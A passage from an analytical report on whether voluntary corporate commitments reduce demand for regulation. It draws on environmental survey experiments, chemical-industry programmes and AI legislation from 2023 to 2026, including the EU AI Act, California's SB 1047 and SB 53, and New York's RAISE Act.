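The effects also varied with people's politics. Among people on the left and those who cared strongly about the environment, the promises reduced support for regulation and the accusation roughly restored it. On the right, support rose slightly but not significantly after the promises, and the accusation tended to raise it further. Dana and Nadler likewise found that the same announcement affects people differently depending on their politics. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide opposite shifts in different groups, which matters in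 the United States, where a bill may need votes from both parties.

The Swiss result suggests that breaking a promise may do AI companies less political damage than critics hope, because people may think worse of a company without demanding a new law. Kolcava concludes that organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, is a better check on companies than short-term shifts in public opinion. This qualifies the earlier argument that a scandal would bring a strong campaign. A scandal might still lead to one, but campaigners would have to organise it, because public opinion may not be enough by itself.

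### Terms for accepting self-regulation

People's views of voluntary action also depend on how much supervision comes with it. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, measured this in a conjoint experiment, in which 1,941 Swiss citizens each made five choices between pairs of policies whose features varied at random. The policies addressed either climate-damaging investments or pesticides, and differed in how to reach a target the government had already set.

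| Feature | Least popular version | Most popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the measures | Companies alone (32%) | Companies, campaign groups and parliament together (65%) |
| Who checks companies' reports | Nobody (37%) | The administration and campaign groups (60%) |
| What companies report | A confidential report | A public report (13 points higher) |
| What happens if companies miss the target | No binding rules | Binding rules by 2025 (18 points higher) |

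The percentages show how often people chose a policy with that feature. They do not mean that 32% of Swiss citizens want companies to decide alone, because everyone had to choose one of two policies and may have liked the other even less.

Parliament alone, at about 43%, did better than companies alone but worse than any combination of two groups. This fits the American surveys in which people distrusted both companies and politicians. The threat of binding rules was also more popular the sooner the rules would apply. Threatening binding rules by 2045 added only 5 points, so distant threats seem to reassure people much less.

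In a separate part of the survey, Kolcava and colleagues found a drawback to shared decisions. They told some people that business and campaign groups had designed a policy before parliament adopted it, and these people were about five percentage points less likely to name parliament among those most responsible for the result. If an AI safety scheme failed after companies and evaluators had helped design it, voters might likewise be less sure which officials to blame.

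These results suggest that AI companies' voluntary programmes would be more popular if they included public reports, outside checks and an early date for binding rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related case for audits, citing polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to company self-assessment, and even to direct testing by the government. But a popular programme does not necessarily lower demand for a law. In the Swiss experiment, the most popular programmes included a law ready to apply if the companies failed.

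### What people want from AI rules

In the closest experiment on AI, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied who people think should write the rules. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose nine times between two proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in purpose (safety or innovation), in who developed them (governments or technology firms) and in scope (national or international).

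A proposal's purpose mattered most, and people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that aimed at safety. Who wrote the rules made only about a quarter as much difference, with people generally preferring governments. In the workplace there was no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Americans preferred governments, but even proposals with less popular features, including being written by technology firms, scored above the midpoint for support on average.

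The preference for government was also unstable. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, so people's first answers may have shown hardly any preference. This doesn't make the average wrong, but it suggests that many people hadn't thought much about the question before.

In these results, people seem to care more about whether rules protect them than about who drafts them, which might reassure a company. However, the experiment cannot show whether a voluntary commitment makes people less interested in legislation. It compared rules written by governments with rules written by companies, rather than a law with no law, and participants did not read about anything an AI company had already done.

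Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation in general, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Another survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), linked trust in AI companies to lower support for strong regulation, but the link became insignificant after controlling for perceived risk. These results suggest that trust reduces demand for regulation mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. However, they are correlations, and people who already think AI is safe may trust the companies for that reason.

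### Warnings about extinction

AI companies warn that their own product might be catastrophic, which plastic manufacturers rarely do. Critics argue that such warnings help the companies by distracting people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

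Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

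The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third, with 4,800 Americans, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. These results are evidence against a large distraction effect, but they do not rule out a small one.

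Hoes and Gilardi measured attention to risks more fully than demand for regulation. They asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development and asked others about AI policies, but their article does not report the effects on these answers. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that warnings might still influence which problems institutions fund and regulators notice, even if individual readers are not distracted.

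Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when messages describe closer harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. They support this with message tests on 1,063 people. If they are right, an AI executive who talks about extinction may frighten people without creating much pressure for a law.

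None of this shows what happens when the warning comes from a company. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that varies whether articles, including some about large-scale dangers, use human-like language for AI. Like Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, the articles vary in what they say about AI but not in whether they come from a company that profits from it. A reader might find a warning from Amodei more convincing than one from a newspaper because it could hurt his business, or less convincing because it makes his product sound powerful.

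### What carries over to AI

In the environmental experiments, voluntary action reduced demand for a law most when the whole industry joined. Of the experiments' findings, this one probably applies best to AI, and it suggests that AI companies will find it difficult to forestall regulation. They disagree publicly about how much regulation they want, and important developers are missing from joint promises such as the Paris Call.

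However, voters respond to the breadth they perceive. Someone who has heard of only three AI companies may read a headline about "leading AI companies" agreeing to outside testing and think it covers the whole industry. When four chief executives backed a slower pace in September 2026, the agreement looked broad, but endorsing an essay required almost nothing of them. It resembled the broad but shallow action that reduced demand for regulation in the experiments, except that Amodei also asked the government to step in. None of the environmental experiments seems to have tested companies that restrain themselves while requesting a strict law.

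Everyone in an experiment's treatment group reads about the promise, but few people read safety frameworks outside experiments. If one voter in ten hears of a commitment, and it lowers their support for a law by 10 points, average support falls by one point. Officials and campaigners are more likely to hear of it, so voluntary action may influence them more than voters. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes can dissuade both officials and campaigners from seeking a stricter law.

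Uncertainty about the harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. Shoppers can see whether their food comes in plastic, but they cannot see whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Kolcava argues that people who cannot verify a company's measures rely on shortcuts, such as whether the measures fit its economic interest. A promise to make chatbots more accurate clearly fits that interest because customers want accuracy, but a promise to delay a profitable model does not.

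This is in tension with the theory of costly signals, because people may doubt that a company will keep doing something that costs it money. Some voters could admire Anthropic's six-week training delay, while others could see it as unsustainable. The Swiss experiments suggest that outside checks and a threat of binding rules would help reassure the doubters, since neither depends on the company's continued goodwill.

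The effect of withdrawn promises is even harder to judge from these experiments. The closest case is the greenwashing accusation, which lowered people's opinion of companies but hardly changed the laws they wanted. However, the Swiss retailers had not openly withdrawn a promise, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Voters might see such a withdrawal as honesty, or as proof that only a law can bind the company. The experiments also collected answers minutes after a single reading, which is weak evidence of how people would respond to a promise that changes over several years.

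Researchers could test these possibilities by telling randomly chosen people that one AI company, or all of the leading ones, had promised outside testing. They could also vary whether an auditor had confirmed the promise and whether it was later withdrawn. Participants would then rate a specific bill, and rate it again a month later. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, a study would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting a 3-point effect would take almost 1,600 in each group, which is expensive but well within the budget of a company that wanted to know whether its safety promises had political consequences.

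## Regulatory records from chemicals, energy and other industries

Records from the US chemical industry suggest that companies in a voluntary programme received fewer inspections than they otherwise would have. Fewer inspections are a smaller benefit than avoiding a law, but the records show what regulators did, whereas the survey experiments recorded what people said they wanted. Other records link a good reputation and charitable giving to more attention from policymakers. There is less evidence that voluntary programmes changed companies' conduct.

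### The 33/50 programme

Under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Nobody could enforce the pledges, and companies were "free to renege", as *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation*, published in *Resources*, put it. Of the 10,167 firms the EPA invited, only 1,294 (about one in eight) joined, but they produced 59% of the releases in 1990.

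The EPA said that members would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether members got any relief in practice. They followed 319 manufacturing companies with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995, and compared members with companies that the EPA had also invited in 1991 but that did not join. For each plant, they had records of inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, which could range from a notice of violation to a criminal charge.

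| Share of plants in an average year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' plants with an inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Other plants with an inspection | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Members' plants with an enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Other plants with an enforcement action | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Inspectors still visited a larger share of members' plants than of other plants after the programme began, but the gap narrowed from about seven percentage points to two. If the members' rate had risen as much as the others', it would have reached 35.1%. The actual rate was about 14% lower.

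### Selection bias

Comparisons like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. Suppose that inspectors visit 20% of clean plants and 40% of dirty plants each year, and that joining a programme makes no difference to them. If clean plants are more likely to join, the figures might look like this:

| | Clean plants | Dirty plants | Share inspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 80 | 20 | 24% |
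| Stayed out | 20 | 80 | 36% |

Because of selection bias, members appear to get a third fewer inspections, although the programme did nothing to reduce them. Comparing clean members only with clean non-members would reveal the mistake, since inspectors visit 20% of clean plants whether they join or not.

The 33/50 programme had the opposite bias. Members were much larger than the companies that stayed out, and 42% of them had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of the others. Members were also inspected more often after 1991, so a comparison of those years alone would suggest that joining brought no benefit. But companies that join after a bad spell may also get fewer inspections later simply because the bad spell has ended.

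Innes and Sam therefore used a statistical model that controlled for company size, industry, location, earlier emissions, and past violations and enforcement actions. They also tested whether some hidden trait made companies both more likely to join and less likely to be inspected, and found no evidence of one. In the model, membership reduced a plant's chance of an inspection by 26% by 1995 and the number of inspections by 37%. It reduced the chance of an enforcement action by 44%.

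These estimates depend heavily on the model. In the raw data, average inspections per plant rose by almost the same amount for members as for other companies. Innes and Sam suggest that inspectors were paying more attention to large companies in those years, so members' inspections would have risen faster without the programme. That is plausible, but it means the 37% compares members' actual inspections with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

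The public may have received something in return. Innes and Sam estimate that membership cut releases by more than 45% of members' 1990 level, after correcting for selection bias, which they found in the pollution data. Between 70% and 85% of the reduction came in the first year, which is surprisingly fast for companies that might have had to redesign a factory, and some may have joined with cuts already planned. But members had reduced their releases by only 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for companies that stayed out, so members were not simply signing up for a target they had nearly met. Innes and Sam also acknowledge a 2007 paper by Vidovic and Khanna, who argued that the programme's apparent effect on pollution disappears after accounting for changes over time.

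The study gives some support to the idea that companies joined the programme to forestall stricter rules. Once the model allowed for other differences, companies were more likely to join if their plants were in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that could campaign for such rules. But the reward Innes and Sam measured was lighter enforcement of an existing law, and they did not test whether the programme prevented a new one.

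### Reputation, charity and access

Companies need access to lawmakers before they can influence a law. *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (Werner, 2015) measured this access by testimony to Congress. Using 11 years of data on the large US companies in the S&P 500, it found that those with better reputations for social responsibility had more access. The strength of the link depended on how politically active a company already was and on the policymakers' party.

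Selection bias is also a concern, because a well-run company might both earn a good reputation and be good at getting invitations to testify. Werner's data include the companies' finances and political activity, which helps to separate these explanations but cannot rule out every other difference between companies. Testimony is also an imperfect measure of influence. A committee may hear from a chief executive because it values the company's advice or because the company's product has just hurt someone, and it may still write a strict law after a polite hearing.

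Some companies seem to use charity to gain political influence. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, examined grants from the charitable foundations of large US corporations. They identified the issues each company lobbied on and the members of Congress whose committees handled those issues. When a legislator became more relevant to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that legislator's district. The study compared the same company and district over time, so a foundation's constant support for its home town would not produce this result.

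They then compared charitable grants with contributions from companies' political action committees, which they assumed were entirely political. A 10% increase in the number of shared issues was associated with a 6.4% rise in political contributions but only a 0.4% rise in charitable grants. The ratio implies that about 6.3% of corporate charity is political. That share of the $18 billion US companies gave to charity in 2014 is $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what their political committees gave to candidates. The estimate assumes that a committee seat increases the usefulness of both kinds of giving equally. If the effect is twice as large for political contributions, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6%.

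That study did not measure what companies got for their money. *Hall of Mirrors*, a later study by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), looked at public comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given the non-profit money the year before. Their comments also tended to be more alike than those of other pairs.

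Regulators seemed to respond. When at least one of a company's recent grantees had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 0.16 standard deviations closer to the company's comment than to those of other companies that had commented without help from a grantee. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company 33% more often than those other companies.

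Wells Fargo objected that a proposed limit on banks' speculative trading would require checks on every transaction. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a grant from the bank, complained that the rule was too complex. Regulators changed the wording to address the concern about individual transactions. They may simply have agreed with the objection, which they said a number of commenters had raised.

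Bertrand and colleagues could not observe every contact between companies and regulators, but their result did not change when they allowed for lobbying expenditure, and grants made after the comments did not predict it. A company might be buying a non-profit's opinion, or it might be amplifying a group that already agreed with it. In either case, an official who doesn't know about the grant could be misled by taking the two comments as independent. The same risk would arise if an AI company funded a safety organisation that later endorsed its preferred bill.

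### Whether members changed their conduct

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme, began as a response to public distrust. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's US trade association launched the programme and required all its members to adopt it. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

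King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They took the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996 and weighted them by toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, then combined the results by company. Of the about 1,500 companies, 130 were members in 1990.

Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to join the programme, which is the reverse of the usual worry about selection. Dirtier companies generally improved faster the following year, perhaps because they had easier cuts left to make, so their joining should have made the programme look good. But when King and Lenox controlled for how dirty companies were to begin with, members improved more slowly than non-members.

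King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. However, only companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about membership in this test. They also point out that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

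The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but most of the acceleration in cuts after 1990 came from companies outside Responsible Care. A trade association could still have truthfully cited the industry-wide figure when promoting the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made companies look alike and shifted attention to non-members. They also observe that the association was protecting a shared reputation, which it could do by changing public perception without reducing pollution.

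The industry replied that it had since replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Effective programmes usually have pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation behind them, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King discusses the research.

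Electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge with the US Department of Energy, hoping to avoid a law on climate change by promising to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied the programme's results from 1995 to 2000 and found that members as a group did not reduce their emissions significantly more than other utilities. Early joiners did, but late joiners did no better than non-members and had invested significantly less in environmental improvements than early joiners.

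When a company joins therefore gives some indication of how seriously it takes a promise. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators. They had also made environmental efforts before the programme began, so joining may not explain all of their later cuts. Late joiners could share the programme's reputation without doing much, because it had no penalties. Apple, the last company to sign the White House commitments on AI, likewise came last in the audit, though it had had little time to act.

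In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept their commitments to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through. So a regulator who rewards a commitment with fewer inspections, as the EPA seems to have done, may weaken the pressure that makes companies keep it.

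### The German pledge and the energy tax

Germany offers a clearer example of companies trying to avoid a particular measure. In 1995 the country's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report that, in return, the government signalled it would not introduce an energy tax. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

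This looks like forestalling because the government openly linked its decision to the pledge. But Böhringer and Rutherford note that governments were increasingly reluctant to tax or regulate firms for fear of harming production and employment. A government with these fears might have dropped the tax anyway and welcomed the pledge as a respectable reason. The pledge was also easier to keep than it looked, because much of East Germany's industry had closed in the early 1990s and emissions had already fallen from their 1990 level before the pledge.

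The deal did not last either. After the 1998 election, a new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced a tax on electricity and raised taxes on fuel from 1999, although manufacturers paid reduced rates. If the pledge worked, it delayed the tax increases by about four years and perhaps helped industry win the reduced rates. In Egorov and Harstad's model, self-regulation can delay a rule in this way without preventing it.

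*Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, a comparison of four countries, concludes that such agreements depend on whether regulators can credibly commit to them. They are harder to make where power is fragmented, because one part of government cannot promise what another will do. In the United States, for example, a president could offer AI companies light regulation in exchange for voluntary testing, but could not stop a state legislature from passing a strict law the next month. AI companies therefore have less to gain from such an agreement than German industry had, unless Congress overrides the states.

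### Comparing these industries with AI

The biggest obstacle to a similar study of AI is measurement. King and Lenox could compare companies because US law made plants report their toxic releases every year, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies publish no comparable annual figure for how dangerous their models are. Counting accidents would not solve the problem, because serious ones are so rare that even a careless laboratory may go years without one.

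There are also far fewer AI companies to study. Innes and Sam's sample had 319 companies, while only 16 signed the White House commitments and fewer still build the most advanced models. With so few, one unusual company can change the average, and there is no good comparison group if every leading developer has signed.

Supervision is easier when an industry has few companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had few companies, little competition and a government regulator that could step in. The industry's association twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely. An outside evaluator's criticism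 would have more force if a regulator could act on it, as the nuclear regulator did.

AI regulators also have less to offer in return for good behaviour. The EPA already inspected companies routinely, so it could reward 33/50 members with fewer inspections. US officials have no comparable programme of AI inspections to relax, though they can reward a company with contracts, invitations to testify, or a say in writing the rules. Researchers can observe some of these rewards. Testimony and comments on proposed rules are public, and tax records show which non-profits a corporate foundation supports, so they could repeat the studies by Werner and by Bertrand and colleagues for AI companies. Grants from individual executives or investors would be harder to trace.

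Comparing whole industries would still involve selection bias. Nash points out that trade associations adopted environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments thought untrustworthy or unsafe. Those industries were already likely to face more regulation, so codes and strict laws would tend to appear together even if the codes made the laws weaker than they would otherwise have been. AI companies have made many safety promises amid similar distrust, so if governments regulate AI more strictly than ordinary software, that will not prove that the promises failed to soften the rules.

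## AI laws from 2023 to 2026: what companies asked for and what governments did

There are too few leading AI companies for a statistical study like those of chemical plants, but legislatures publish successive drafts of their bills, and companies often publish their letters about the bills. These records show that companies changed the wording of some AI laws, most clearly in California. Companies have had much less visible success with the Trump administration, which has restricted models from both firms that wanted strict rules and firms that wanted light ones.

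### Reading influence from drafts

To test whether a company influenced a law, one can compare its request with the drafts before and after it, and with the final law. Suppose a bill requires a safety audit every year, a company asks for one every two years, and the requirement in the next draft is every two years. The company may have caused the change. This is more likely if the bill's author says so, and less likely if the governor and a dozen other companies asked for the same thing.

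Comparing what companies asked for with what governments did can overstate or understate the industry's influence. A company may ask for something because it expects to get it anyway, as OpenAI may have done with California's SB 813. A legislator may also weaken a bill before publishing it to avoid a fight with the industry, in which case the published drafts will not show the industry's influence.

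The evidence that a company influenced a government is strong if the government moved towards the company's specific request, or adopted its existing practice, and no other explanation fits as well. It is weak if the result matches the request but others wanted it too, or if the government had its own reasons. There is no evidence if the government did not move towards the request or has not yet decided. Even then, the company may have privately prevented a worse outcome for itself.

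### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. Models like OpenAI's GPT-3 were hard to classify because people can use them for both purposes.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper, which *Time* later obtained. The company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself and asked officials to drop an amendment that could have classed such models as high-risk on the grounds that people might mistake their output for human work. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 left that wording out but added separate duties for developers of "foundation models". Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so it is hard to credit OpenAI alone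 with the change.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The AI developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. But the three governments also wanted European companies to catch up with American ones, and might have taken this position without the lobbying.

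The negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached that December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini had passed at the time. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

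Mistral's models were then below the threshold, so the company avoided the heavier duties for a while. The threshold also has an obvious justification, since it puts those duties on the most capable models. The Act is therefore weak evidence of company influence, and the final text was stricter than either OpenAI or Mistral had wanted.

### The European code of practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about 1,000 participants. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

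The code's safety chapter builds on the companies' own safety frameworks. A developer of a model with systemic risk has to write a framework, define in advance which risks it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. It also has to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's refusal is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole got its way, since a company that had controlled the drafting would presumably have signed.

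Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the drafters held separate workshops with the model developers. Between drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. The remaining compulsory risks are chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most of these were already in company frameworks. The change might reflect the workshops, but it is weak evidence of lobbying influence because it might also reflect the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only dangers specific to the most capable models.

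In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused that month, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. It did not propose a similar delay for the main duties on general-purpose models, and its power to enforce them began in August 2026. The companies got part of what they wanted, but this too is weak evidence of their influence, because the technical standards for high-risk systems really were late and the US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

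### California's SB 1047

California is a better test because one company made specific requests and the bill's author responded in public. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

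In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly objected that the state could penalise a developer before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to prescribe good precautions, so it wanted the law to give companies a strong reason to prevent catastrophes and let them work out how. It also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

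Wiener amended the bill in August, removing the agency and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The state could still go to court over an imminent threat. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not every change Anthropic requested. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

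This is strong evidence of influence, and the influence weakened the bill. Anthropic's safety reputation probably helped, because a leading developer's endorsement would have been very useful to Senator Wiener, whose critics said the bill would ruin the industry. He made substantial concessions to get that endorsement but received only a lukewarm letter.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments, while Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, but gave different reasons from OpenAI's. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, whereas Newsom rejected the idea that California had no role. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security".

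Even if Newsom concealed his reasons, the veto is weak evidence that AI companies changed the outcome. Investors, academics and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also told him they opposed the bill.

### SB 53 and the safety frameworks

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how to regulate advanced AI. In June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these measures into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It has been in force since January 2026.

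The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| Earlier voluntary practice | Duty under SB 53 | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
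| Publishing a safety framework | Write, publish and comply with one | Which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are enough |
| Publishing test results with a new model | Publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | Which tests to run, and what to redact for security or trade secrets |
| Changing the framework at any time | Publish significant changes and the reasons within 30 days | Whether to weaken it |
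| Hiring outside evaluators | Describe how far it used them | Whether to use any |
| Disclosing serious incidents | Report them to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Very little |

The law's most important requirement is that companies comply with their own frameworks. Before 2026 a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment, but California can now fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore addresses decoupling directly, but it does much less about vague or weak frameworks. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic.

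A company can also keep one framework to comply with the law and a stronger one for its reputation, as Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of doing. Even if SB 53 had covered the framework containing Anthropic's promise to pause, it would have let the company remove that promise as long as it explained the change.

SB 53 is strong evidence that companies' voluntary practices can shape the content of a law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. Bengio and colleagues report more generally that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. The law's requirement for a framework, with thresholds and safeguards chosen by the developer, would be hard to explain if companies had not been publishing such documents since 2023.

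The frameworks may have made a mild law easier to pass, though they did not prevent legislation. SB 1047 would have banned some releases, whereas SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions and carry them out. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is probably the main reason for the difference, because Wiener then needed a bill the governor would sign. The signalling theory also fits, since companies had shown that the practices were manageable, and so does capture, since the leading companies had the least to change. The drafts alone are not enough to distinguish signalling from capture.

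The evidence of lobbying on particular clauses is weaker. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement a few days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Several industry groups opposed the bill, and no public record shows who secured the change. In August, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law grants only a small part of that request, by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports.

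### New York and federal preemption

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The final version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than SB 53, and takes effect in January 2027.

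Hochul moved in the direction the industry wanted, but this is weak evidence of its influence. She could also defend a common standard for two large states on its merits, and the White House was threatening states that regulated AI heavily.

The companies had disagreed about whether states should regulate advanced AI. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote had many causes, including opposition from governors of both parties who wanted to keep their powers, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. It also counts against the view that large technology companies can get whatever they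 ask for.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to supersede state laws his administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. His next major order on AI, in June 2026, did not mention preemption, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. By autumn 2026, several bills in circulation would have overridden state laws on advanced AI, but Congress had not passed any of them.

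### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic and the Defense Department clashed over the company's attempt to limit what the government itself could do with its AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a clause, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 6 March the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

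NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic. Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, but the Pentagon still had an AI supplier.

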